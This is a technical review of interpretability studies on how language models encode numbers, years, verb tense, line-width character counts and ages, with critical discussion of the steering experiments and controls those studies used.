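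Researchers need a null distribution and an uncertainty interval for every effect. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) shows why, with an edit to a model's hidden states in 93 continuations of logic problems. The target token's log-probability rose by 0.0021, 0.0041, 0.0057 and 0.0070 at doses of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and fell when the dose was negative. Despite this regular response, the 95 per cent interval for the edit's advantage over random pushes of the same length, from −0.00005 to 0.0119, just includes zero.

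A stricter control for Cacioli's probe would be to shuffle the 26 numbers, refit the probe and shift the hidden states along the new direction. The shuffled probe would also fit perfectly, and its direction, unlike most random ones, would lie where the hidden states for numbers vary. If it moved the answers as far as the real direction did, the fourfold advantage would have little to do with magnitude. Zhu and colleagues used a similar control for prediction, assigning each addition problem a random number that didn't appear in it and training probes to predict that number. These probes did consistently worse than the probes for the real inputs, so the real probes were using some information in the hidden states.

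### Testing one PLS component at a time

The PLS fits for Llama 2 kept up to 17 components for a single property, and Popper's birth year responded well to some components and badly to others. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, provide a way to check whether a component predicts anything beyond chance. They split the examples randomly in half, fit one component on the first half, use it to predict the quantity in the second, and correlate the predictions with the true values. After J such splits, they convert each correlation r to z = arctanh r and compute

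t = z̄ / (S · √(1/J + n₂/n₁)),

where z̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the z values, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two halves. The term n₂/n₁ corrects for the fact that all the splits reuse the same examples. Without it, 50 splits would make t about seven times larger.

This formula needs at least 25 examples and a stable rank of at least 3. Stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the variance along the largest principal component, after scaling every entry of the hidden state to the same variance. Cacioli's 26 numbers barely meet the first condition, and they would fail the second if that component held more than a third of the variance. For such cases Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend shuffling the true values many times, refitting on the same splits, and counting how often the shuffled data do at least as well as the real data.

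To test a second component, they remove what the first one explains and repeat the procedure, stopping at the first component that fails. This catches later components that only fit noise, which might be the case for Popper's component 6. A component can pass and still be a poor choice for steering. When the entries of the hidden states are correlated, PLS may need several components to predict a quantity that depends on a single direction, and the later ones then correct the first without representing anything separate. The test results also apply only to the components in their original order, so if a researcher rotates them to get axes that are easier to interpret, the new axes have not been tested for significance.

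Lenartowicz and Plisiecki tried the method on word embeddings and infrared spectra, but not on probes of a language model's hidden states.

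## Years and the choice of verb tense

After the words "In 1960 there", a natural next word is "was". After "In 2060 there", it is "will" or "is". A model has to map thousands of possible years to a few verb forms, and the prompt doesn't contain the year at which the verb changes, so the model must have learned it in training. When comparing numbers, Qwen2.5 represented size by degrees and then converted it into a yes or a no. For tense, a single direction controls the verb, but it isn't clear whether that direction still represents the year or only a label such as "past".

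### How GPT-2 picks a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied a related task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, using GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Their prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so the next token should be a number above 32. Over 10,000 prompts, the total probability of later years exceeded that of the start year and earlier years by an average of 81.7 percentage points. The probability jumped just after the start year and fell off 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because wars and pilgrimages in the training text rarely last longer.

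The researchers looked for the parts responsible by giving one component at a time the start year 01 instead of the real one, and letting its altered output reach the answer only along chosen routes. A component that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 1, which makes the answer worse. The parts that mattered most were seven attention heads and the MLP steps of the last four layers. The heads copy the start year to the end of the prompt, and the last three MLP steps raise the scores of later years. When only these parts received the real start year, the difference was still 72.7 per cent. When all the other parts received it instead, the difference was −36.6 per cent, so GPT-2 mostly chose impossible end years.

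Several neurons make the comparison together, because a single neuron can only scale a fixed pattern of scores up or down, and the correct pattern changes with the start year. The combined outputs of the ten most important neurons in one MLP step roughly reproduce the comparison. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reanalysed the same step with a transcoder, a trained substitute that reproduces an MLP's output from a few active features at a time. Some features responded to start years within a certain range and raised the scores of later years. A handful of these features recovered most of GPT-2's performance.

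Hanna and colleagues found an ordered scale of years in GPT-2. When they plotted the hidden states entering the MLP steps on two principal components, the states lay in order of start year. But removing those components changed the answers little. They also applied LEACE, a method that erases whatever a linear probe could use to recover the year, to the output of the attention heads. The difference fell from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent, so most of the ability survived. They write that the scale may matter to GPT-2, but "our experiments struggle to prove this causally".

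They also do not rule out that the circuit is a lookup table that retrieves a memorised set of later years for each start year. Its mistakes fit a fairly inflexible mechanism. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 uses the same circuit and again predicts a later year, although the war must have started earlier.

### The current year implied by a verb

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, from August 2026, tests a choice between tenses instead of a choice among a hundred end years. The prompt is "In [year] there". The researchers add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. They group the last three because the present tense can also describe the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". On average, the five words receive more than 90 per cent of the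 probability in every model they tested.

A model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, the implied year is 2022. Across 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. An older method, based on the month whose texts a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

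The year at which the model switches tense seems to come from word counts in its training data. OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, learned from a large web collection and then from a smaller curated one. The researchers counted the verbs that follow "In [year] there" in samples of each. The counts imply a current year of 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second. The 7-billion-parameter model's implied year was 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second. A model could therefore produce much of this behaviour from a table of years and their usual verbs, without placing years on an ordered scale.

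### Swapping years from 1000 to 4000

The researchers suggest that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 may recall a verb's tense from the year, much as it recalls a city's country. Their formal hypothesis has only two variables, the year and the tense it determines. But they call the subspace they find "year-type", which suggests an intermediate step in which the year determines a type (past, or present and future) and the type determines the verb.

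They tested this with interchange interventions on prompts of the form "In [year], there", with years from 1000 to 4000. Copying part of the activation for 3200 into a run on 1789 should change "was" to "is" or "will". They kept only prompts that the model had completed with the expected tense. The two years required different tenses in 86 per cent of the pairs. They then used distributed alignment search to look for one direction to swap at each token and layer, fitting on 20,480 pairs and testing on 1,024 others.

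The study found one that worked from layer 4 to layer 22 at the last token of the year, which is the final digit because OLMo 2 splits 2002 into "200" and "2". The study shows its main IIA scores only in a plot, but it gives numbers for its controls, some of which appear below.

| Layer | Random direction | Phrases without a year | Four-digit numbers in sums | Prompt in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
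| 0 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 18 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 22 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 24 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 31 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The last column gives scores for the same fitted directions on prompts such as "IN 1789 THERE", where the model has to write "WAS" or "WILL". These scores are lower than those for ordinary prompts at every layer, so the ordinary score at layer 4 must be above 0.74. Swaps along a random direction never changed the tense, and they scored 0.14 only because both years in some pairs already required the same tense.

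The same search in a copy of the network with random weights scored 0 at every layer. This control is less informative than it seems, because a working model would score 14 per cent without any effective edit. The untrained copy presumably wasn't predicting any of the five verbs.

### What the controls leave open

For the second control, the researchers copied activations from phrases that contain no year but call for the present tense, such as "In summary there" and "In Amsterdam there", and pasted them into prompts with past years. In roughly the first twelve layers this almost never changed the verb, which is good evidence that the direction in those layers has to do with numbers.

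The middle layers are harder to explain. The peak of 46 per cent is a substantial effect, although the paper describes it as below random guessing. Every pair in this test required a change of tense, so an edit with no effect would score 0. An activation with no year in it moved the verb from past to present almost half the time. One explanation is that the direction at layers 16 and 18 carries something close to the tense itself, which "In summary" has and "In 1789" lacks. However, the scores vary erratically from layer to layer, and with only eleven phrases, a few odd ones could affect the results.

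In the third control, the researchers took the activation at a number that was not a date, in a sum such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", and pasted it into a prompt about a year. This worked every time at layers 1 to 4 and in more than 90 per cent of cases up to layer 8, after which the effect faded. They conclude that the direction responds to any number that looks like a year in early layers, and only to dates in later ones.

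This test can only show shifts towards the past, because the nine prompts with sums contain no four-digit number above 2001. The score of 0 at the last layer also implies that all the base prompts started on the present or future side, since any on the past side would have counted as successes without any change. Pasting a sum containing 3200 into a prompt about 1789 would test shifts towards the future.

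The researchers also set the output of attention or MLP steps to zero for five layers at a time. The tense changed most when they did this in early layers at the year's tokens and in late layers at the end of the prompt. The information apparently moves from the year to the final token, which would explain why swaps at the year stop working after layer 22.

### A threshold or a stored category

The main test, swapping 3200 into 1789, would change "was" to "will" under either of two mechanisms. In one, the hidden state at the edited layer represents the year as a position on a scale, and later layers determine whether it is after about 2024. In the other, the model has already classified the year as "past" or "not past" by that layer, and the direction carries only that result.

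The researchers' search method makes them more likely to find a category than a scale. Distributed alignment search keeps whatever direction best flips the tense, and a direction that encodes the final decision does this very well. In number comparison, Hindupur and colleagues used the same search after layer 15 and found a direction that encodes the answer as one of two values. The choice of years also makes it harder to tell a category from a scale. If the researchers drew the years evenly from 1000 to 4000, only about 1.4 per cent lie within 20 years of 2024, where the two would differ most visibly. Keeping only prompts with the expected tense would remove some of those.

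*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests such hypotheses against each other. The study asked Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's first LLaMA model, to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds. It compared four procedures that always give the right answer but store different intermediate results. The two that store yes-or-no results, such as whether the price is above the lower bound, reached an IIA of about 0.85, which matches the model's accuracy on the task. The other two, which store the midpoint of the bounds or the interval as a whole, peaked at about 0.72. Random directions scored about 0.50 for the first pair and 0.60 for the second. Alpaca therefore probably stores the results of the two checks. None of the four procedures swapped the price itself, so the model could still hold a graded price at an earlier point.

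For tense, the simplest separating experiment is a graded push, like the ones that moved birth years in Llama 2. Take prompts with the years 1500, 1950 and 2010, shift each along the fitted direction in small steps, and record the α at which the verb changes. A second experiment would move the boundary. The current-year study mentions in a footnote that "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there" should continue with "were", because the sentence is told from 2030. The two mechanisms make these predictions:

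| Edit | Year on a scale, read with a threshold | Category already formed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 3200 into "In 1789, there" | Past changes to future | Past changes to future |
| Push 1500, 1950 and 2010 towards the future | 2010 changes first and 1500 last | All three change at about the same α |
| Copy 2027 from an ordinary prompt over 2050 in "In 2040, they said that in 2050 there" | Changes to past, because 2027 is before 2040 | No change, because 2027 and 2050 are both "not past" |

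The push doesn't require evenly spaced years, since only the order in which the verbs change matters. The result could also be mixed. The years' positions might rise steeply between about 1990 and 2050 and hardly at all outside that range, so that 2010 changes early while 1500 and 1950 change together. Based on the controls, the early and middle layers might also differ, in which case the researchers would have to repeat the push at several layers.

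The second experiment needs a model that can change tense at a different year when told to, and the smaller models may fail at this. In an instruction before each prompt, the researchers told a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that the current year was some target between 1900 and 2250. After training with such instructions, it stated the target year correctly for 94.6 per cent of the targets. But the year at which its verbs changed tense matched the target for only 1.7 per cent, and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the newer models, with 53.3 per cent, so it is the more promising one to edit.

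Changing the weights worked better. Using the editing method MEMIT on layers 7 to 10 of the small OLMo 2, the researchers moved the boundary to within six years of each of eight targets, from 1988 to 2223. However, they trained each edit on 80 per cent of the years between the old boundary and the new one, so it may have replaced the stored tense year by year rather than moved a threshold. A better test would be to train the edit on only a few years near the new boundary. If later layers compare a graded year with a threshold, the untrained years between the two boundaries should change tense as well.

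## Character counts and the decision to break a line

In text of fixed width, such as old emails and scanned articles, every line ends before it exceeds some number of characters, and a model that continues the text has to break its lines at the same width. The width varies between documents and the prompt doesn't state it, so the model can't rely on a memorised value. It could do that for verb tense, memorising which years go with "was", because training fixes the year at which its verbs change tense.

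Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, decides when to break a line. Their main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters, whose unfinished last line is 42 characters long and ends with the word "called". The next word, "aluminum.", would add ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop, and bring the line to 52. The model should therefore start a new line, and it gives the newline token a probability of 0.79.

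To break a line in the right place, the model needs the number of characters already on the line, the width of the earlier lines, and the length of the next word. It receives text as tokens rather than letters, and the tokens don't include their lengths.

### A count on a curve

In its first two layers, the model estimates the number of characters in the current line. Attention heads in these layers together produce an estimate of roughly four characters, a typical token's length, for each token since the last newline, and they correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

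To see how the model represents the character count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths between 15 and 150 characters. They averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages traced a twisting curve, something like a helix. Six principal components capture 95 per cent of the variation among these averages. Although the curve is not a single straight direction, a linear probe on the hidden states after layer 1 recovers the count with an R² of 0.985.

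They explain the bends as a way to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. If 150 counts lay along a straight line with a gap δ between neighbours, the last would be 149δ from the first. The model would need either hidden states with very large norms for long lines or gaps too small to survive noise. A curve that bends back on itself keeps all the points at a similar distance from the centre and still separates neighbours. The drawback is that cosine similarity ripples with distance. The average hidden states for two counts have positive cosine similarity when the counts are close, negative when they are further apart, and positive again further out.

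Ten sparse features cover the same curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and fades on either side. At most counts, two features are active. The ranges widen as the count grows, as they do for number-sensitive neurons in animal brains. Probes trained to read the exact count from the hidden state after layer 1 were correspondingly imprecise, with a root-mean-square error of five characters.

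### Finding the end of the line

An attention head computes one vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, and attends most where the product of the two is largest. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, each newline token carries the width of the line it ends. Certain heads, called boundary heads, match that width with the current character count.

A straight number line would be useless for this. If the count i and the width k were positions along one direction, their product would grow with i × k and would have no peak where the two are close. A count of 45 would give 2,250 in a 50-character line and 6,750 in a 150-character line, although the longer line still has 105 characters free. Suppose instead that each number n sits on a circle at the angle ωn. The product is then

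cos(ω(i − k)),

which is largest when i = k. Rotating the count's vector by ωε changes this to cos(ω(i + ε − k)) and moves the peak to k = i + ε, just before the line is full.

Claude's curve has more dimensions than a circle, but the boundary heads do something close to this rotation. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a head's weights act on them, the cosine is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A single head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so several heads with different offsets together produce an evenly spaced scale of characters remaining.

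In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and these representations curve only moderately. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't, much as a straight line separates number pairs in Qwen2.5. On real text, this boundary identifies line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and some errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word.

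### Removing the count and substituting another

Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether the model uses the count subspace by setting the subspace's top principal components to zero at a single early layer. They compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. Zeroing the count components made predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline, which suggests that the model uses the subspace to predict line breaks.

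The more informative experiment replaced one count with another at the end of the "aluminum" passage. For each substituted count c, the edit was

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where a is the original activation, and μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average activations for counts of 42 and c. They made this edit at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", and gave "also" a count six lower to keep the two consistent. They tried it with the whole average vectors and with only their components in the six-dimensional subspace. The six dimensions were enough to change whether the model broke the line.

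In a second sweep, at a later stage, the researchers subtracted the average representation for the true number of characters remaining at the last token and added the average for a different number. This again changed the newline prediction.

The newline prediction therefore depends on which number they substitute, not just on whether they make an edit. It is harder to say how steeply the prediction changes, because the study plots both sweeps as curves and gives no probabilities for particular counts. Averages were available for 150 counts, but the text does not list which ones the study used. Both sweeps also use a single passage with a single next word.

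The newline probability should jump once the count passes 40, the highest count at which "Aluminum." still fits. Changing the count from 42 to 40 should therefore be enough to reverse the decision, and changing it to 10 should add little. If the model's count had a typical error of five characters, and the errors followed a bell curve, the probability would rise more gradually, from about 16 per cent at a count of 35 to 84 per cent at 45. Later layers sharpen the count, so the real rise is probably steeper. Above 50, the newline probability could even fall, because the boundary heads respond to counts just below the line width, and a count of 90 is far above the width of a 50-character line.

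The substituted count is also a poor measure of how large the edit is. If all the averages have length r, the edit has length

r√(2 − 2cos θ),

where θ is the angle between μ₄₂ and μ_c. Because of the ripple, a more distant count can need a shorter edit. With invented cosines of −0.3 for one count and +0.1 for another further away, the lengths would be 1.61r and 1.34r. Gurnee and colleagues varied the target and always applied the full difference between the averages. Multiplying μ_c − μ₄₂ by 0.25, 0.5 and so on would show how the answer depends on the strength of the edit, but for most fractions the result would lie off the curve.

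The researchers also disturbed the count by changing the prompt. Code diffs, which record changes to a file, use the string "@@" as a marker, and some counting heads attend to it as they would to a newline. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of the line, the newline prediction broke down. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the newline probability moderately and left newline as the top prediction, while a few, mostly related to code, disrupted the prediction much more. The effect on the probability was correlated with how much each string drew the heads' attention from its usual target. This relationship is graded in a sense, although the strings also differ in other ways.

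### The same curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the follow-up work uses open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) fitted probes to several of them on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The probes recovered the character count best at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B (R² of 0.79) and layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B (0.87), somewhat later than in Claude. GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7 per cent of the newlines correctly, compared with 63.8 per cent for the much smaller Pythia-410m, so the training text probably matters more than size.

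In the first two principal components, Llama's curve makes one full turn about every 155 characters, close to the width of the text. Principal component analysis tends to turn any smooth path into waves that fit the sampled range, so this match is weaker evidence than it looks. T-Tech did not edit the model's representations, so these results show only what a probe can read from them.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the curve's role by adding a small set of trainable weights to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained these weights only to bring the average hidden state for each count closer to an ideal helix, without scoring the model's predicted text. On 300 documents wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters, line breaks were misplaced by an average of 13.5 characters before training, 7.3 after it, and 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct output.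 The difference between the two methods nearly disappeared when the prompt contained five or more earlier lines.

Better geometry therefore came with better line breaks, but the geometry may not have caused all of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the sharpened representations into the original model, it still performed worse than the trained models. Their clearest figures are for a different task, month arithmetic, where training on geometry raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent and copying the sharpened representations raised it only to 37.3. The training evidently changed other things that the later layers needed. These results are consistent with the substitutions in Claude, because a wrong count can lead to a wrong decision even if a cleaner version of the right count doesn't improve the decision.

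### Repeated words and items in a list

Models often miscount things in the prompt. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 answered correctly. Yet a linear probe recovered the number of words from Llama 3.2 1B's internal representations with an R² above 0.99 from layer 1 onwards.

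The probe's success may not mean much, because it used only 13 prompts, one for each length from 3 to 15, and every extra word also made the prompt longer. Any signal of prompt length would have given the same R².

Venkatesh traced each wrong answer to an MLP step late in the network. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier hidden states, shows which number scores highest at each point. The table gives that number before and after the MLP step that determines the answer.

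| Model | Layer | Leading number before | Leading number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | 10 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24 | 7 | 8 |

Switching off the responsible step changed the wrong answer, so the step contributes to the error. Venkatesh concludes that it overwrites a correct count. Only Llama 3.2 3B clearly fits that description, because in the other two models the leading number was already wrong before that step.

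This study did not shift the count by degrees, but Llama 3.2 1B keeps answering 8 over a range of list lengths. If adding real apples doesn't change the answer, shifting the internal representation along the count direction before layer 14 probably wouldn't either. The response curve would then be flat, even though a probe can recover the count almost perfectly.

Language models can also misstate a count in text when the correct one is readable from their internal representations. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested seven chat models on reporting the length of a bracketed list. Qwen and Gemma 27B often gave a nearby even number for odd lengths, Llama tended to undercount, and OLMo's errors clustered on a few mid-sized numbers. Linear probes could usually still recover the true count. An intervention on the magnitude of a late MLP step did not transfer between models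 with the same weakness on odd lengths.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) attributes counting failures to a mismatch inside the model, where the directions that encode the count are perpendicular to those the output step uses to choose a number. The proposed correction uses a probe to adjust the output scores without changing the hidden states. Perpendicular directions are a plausible cause of failure in the last layers, but in earlier layers they would be weak evidence, because later layers could still move the count into the directions the output step uses.

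### Objects in pictures

The clearest case of a stated count moving in known steps comes from a model that takes images as well as text. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model counted black stones in images and made no mistakes on a test set with up to 49 stones. The researchers then replaced the image encoder's output for k of the stones with background noise. The answer should fall by exactly k, and it did in almost every case for k from 1 to 4, but in only 77.2 per cent of cases at k = 5. In a second set of results, the success rate already declined at four stones and was 73.25 per cent at five. The paper links this decline to shifts in attention when an edit hides many tokens.

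Up to four stones, the model's answer falls by one for each stone erased, the most exact proportional response in any of the experiments on counts. But the edit varies how many objects are erased, so it resembles painting over stones in the picture. It shows that the model's answer depends on each stone's representation. The paper goes further and calls the "hidden number" features found by its probes the true inputs to the counting algorithm, but erasing stones can't establish that because it never shifts a representation of the total.

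*Counting Circuits* (2026) comes closer to the total. It copies activations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B between the two images in each of 100 pairs, which have different numbers of dots, but it only swaps whole counts.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) pushes the hidden states of InternVL2-1B, a small vision-language model, along a direction from a count probe and varies the strength of the push. On four synthetic sets of images, counting improved within a certain range of edit weights and fell below its starting level beyond that range. Random directions made performance steadily worse as the weight grew. This comparison is good evidence that the probe's direction matters, but the paper's accuracy scores don't show whether a stronger push adds one object to the count or several.

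## Ages in short arithmetic problems

Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal character count only with other counts on the model's own curve. They did not test the states between two distant counts, so their results don't show how the answer changes along the way. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved a hidden state from one age to another along a straight path and along a curved one, and recorded the model's answer at each step.

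The prompts are addition problems in words. In one, Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older, and the question is how old Bob is. The prompt ends with "Bob is". Alice's age runs from 1 to 99 and the difference from 1 to 10. Keeping only the problems with answers from 10 to 100 leaves 909 prompts with 91 possible answers. Each answer comes from ten different sums, except 10, which comes from nine.

Wurgaft and colleagues make all the edits at the last token of the prompt, after layer 28 of 32. They chose a late layer so that the model would have finished working out the answer. In the experiments on Karl Popper, the edit came early and at his name, and later layers still had to turn the changed state into a year. The age experiments therefore show how the model represents an answer it is about to write, not how it adds 7 and 5. *Arithmetic in the Wild* studies the addition itself in the same model.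 It finds that Llama reuses one general base-10 method even for months, adding six to August to get 14 and then converting 14 to February.

### Two curves through 91 ages

To build the activation curve, the researchers used principal component analysis to reduce each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 64. They averaged the reduced states for each answer, which gave 91 points. They then joined the points in order of age with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that passes exactly through every point. An age's position u on the curve is its place in that order.

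They built a second curve from the model's answers. For each prompt they recorded the probability of each of the 91 ages, plus "other" for all remaining tokens, and averaged these distributions for each correct answer. They then took the square root of every probability, because the ordinary distance between square roots gives a standard measure of how different two distributions are, the Hellinger distance:

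d(p, q) = √( ½ · Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ).

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Another spline through the 91 averages gives the output curve.

For every pair of ages, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance along the activation curve and along the output curve by adding up many small steps. The two sets of distances have a correlation of 0.999. The straight-line distance between the activation averages has a correlation of only 0.36 with distance along the output curve. The researchers conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry, apart from a change of scale.

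The correlation of 0.999 is less impressive than it looks. The distance along a curve from age 20 to age 50 is the sum of thirty yearly steps, so if the steps are about equally long, the distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of years, whatever the curve's shape. If 91 points were placed at random in 64 dimensions and joined in any order, the steps would differ in length by only about 9 per cent, and the distances along two such independent paths would have a correlation of about 0.999. The correlation is evidence that neighbouring ages are fairly evenly spaced in both the activations and the outputs, or unevenly spaced in the same way. It is not evidence that the ages are in the right order, because the researchers put them in order before fitting.

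The 0.36 is more informative, since nothing in the method forces it to be low. The straight-line distance between two averages is a poor guide to the number of years between them. One likely reason is that the model represents numbers partly by their digits. According to IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models including Llama 3.1 8B represent the integers from 0 to 99 on spirals with several frequencies. If one of these spirals completes a turn every ten numbers, 30 lies nearer to 40 on it than to 35. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for years in the same model. Some features respond to the last digit and become active every ten years, while others represent the decade.

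Another reason is that the comparison mixes straight-line distance with distance along a curve. Suppose the model puts 80 per cent on the correct age and 10 per cent on each neighbouring age. The Hellinger distance between the distributions for 40 and 41 is then 0.66, for 40 and 42 it is 0.95, and for any larger gap it is 1. Straight-line distance in the outputs would therefore also be a poor guide to distance along the output curve. A fairer test would compare straight-line distances with each other, but the study does not report one.

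### Two routes from one age to another

Both edits start at the average activation for one age (t = 0) and end at the average for another (t = 1). The straight-line edit mixes the two averages, while the curve-following edit moves between their positions on the fitted curve. On a path from 36 to 91, for example, the curve-following edit reaches the position for 47 at t = 0.2, so it uses the average activation for 47. At the same t, the straight-line edit uses 80% of the average for 36 plus 20% of the average for 91, a mixture with no particular connection to 47.

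They sampled up to 50 pairs of ages. For each pair, they placed 50 points along each route and ran the model at every point with the same 16 prompts, drawn at random from the 909. The prompts had different correct answers, which the edit was supposed to override, and the reported result is the average over the 16 prompts.

The two edits also replace different amounts of the hidden state. The straight-line edit overwrites all 4,096 entries, while the curve-following edit overwrites only the 64 principal components and leaves the rest of the prompt's own state unchanged. Differences in the results could therefore come partly from this and not only from the shape of the path. Steering along a straight line inside the same 64 components would separate the two causes. Wurgaft and colleagues draw such a line when they compare the shapes of paths, but they don't report steering along it.

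### What happens to the answer

Probability passes from each age to the next in order along the curve, but jumps between ages that are not neighbours along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues call these jumps "teleportation". In the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens was higher than that of any single candidate answer. Wurgaft and colleagues base these findings on plots of the probabilities and don't measure how often the jumps occur or how large they are.

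It does put a number on how natural the outputs are, with a measure that Wurgaft and colleagues call energy. At each of the 50 points they find the closest distribution q on the output curve to the model's distribution p, and they add up

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢ·qᵢ).

The sum inside the logarithm is the overlap between the two distributions. An overlap of 1 adds nothing to the energy, and smaller overlaps add more. For ages, the energy was 5.21 (standard error 0.09) along the curve and 13.49 (standard error 0.29) along the straight line. Over 50 points, these totals correspond to a typical overlap of about 0.90 for the curve and 0.76 for the straight line.

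If each natural distribution put all its probability on one age, moving that probability to another age at a steady rate, with none going elsewhere, would give an energy of about 7.7. The straight line's energy is nearly twice that, which fits the report that probability leaks to other ages and to unrelated tokens.

Energy is computed from the nearest point anywhere on the output curve, whether or not that point matches the intended age. A model that answered 36 at all 50 points, or switched cleanly from 36 to 91 halfway, would therefore have an energy close to 0. Only the plots show that the answers pass through the ages in between.

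### How much of the order comes from the method

The curve-following edit has a large advantage. Each average on the curve comes from prompts with the same correct answer, say 47, and the edit pastes that average into the token from which the model produces its answer, a few layers before the end. It would be surprising if the model did not then answer 47. The researchers also numbered the averages by age, so equal steps in t are equal steps in age, and the answer should rise in proportion to t. The spacing of the answers therefore follows from the researchers' numbering, whereas in the earlier experiments on birth years it was a finding.

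The method fixes the outcome in advance except between averages, and for ages those gaps are short. Two ages picked at random are about 31 years apart on average, so a path of 50 points has one or two points per year, and most points lie within a few months of an average with a known answer. A control would be to fit the curve through only 10, 20, 30 and so on, and check whether the model outputs 47 at the position for 47. If it did, the curve would predict activations that the researchers had not supplied. The test would probably fail if the model represents numbers partly by their last digit, because every age used to fit the curve would end in 0.

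The interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers led the study, calls the results striking in its summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, because the two geometries "need not align at all". That is true of activations in general, but much less so of the last token at layer 28, where the hidden state is used almost entirely to determine the next word. States that lead to similar predictions would tend to lie near each other there, even if the model had no deeper map of ages. Repeating the experiment in earlier layers would show where the alignment begins.

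In the only outside critique on this point, the blog post *Single Token Geometry 04*, deepmanifold warns that the technique could turn out to be "an empirical interpolation method with manifold language". The post is weak evidence because it reports no experiments and spends much of its length on the blogger's own theory of neural networks, but the concern about interpolation is reasonable for the ages task.

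The straight-line result is harder to attribute to the method, because its end points are also averages with known answers and nothing forces the points between them to produce unrelated words. It shows that a mixture of the states for 36 and 91 is not a state for an age in the sixties, at least at this token and layer. The result also matters for edits that add multiples of one vector, since that vector is often the difference between two averages.

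Wurgaft and colleagues list as a limitation that all their experiments change the model's output directly, and say that changing an intermediate quantity would be more interesting. For ages, one could fit a curve at the token where the prompt states Alice's age, move her age along it, and check whether the model's answer for Bob's age changes to match. If Bob is 5 years older, moving Alice's age from 20 to 30 should change the answer from 25 to 35. The curve would be fitted to average representations labelled with Alice's age, but the measured output would be Bob's age, so the model would have to do the addition for the answer to change correctly.

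### Searching for the path from the answers

They also ran the experiment in reverse, which requires fewer assumptions. They took 20 evenly spaced distributions along the output curve, for example from 36 to 91, and searched for activations that would make the model produce them. The search started from a straight line and adjusted ten control points, using only the first 32 principal components. It did not use the positions of the intermediate averages, so if it still ended up near the activation curve, the curve would be more than a product of the fitting.

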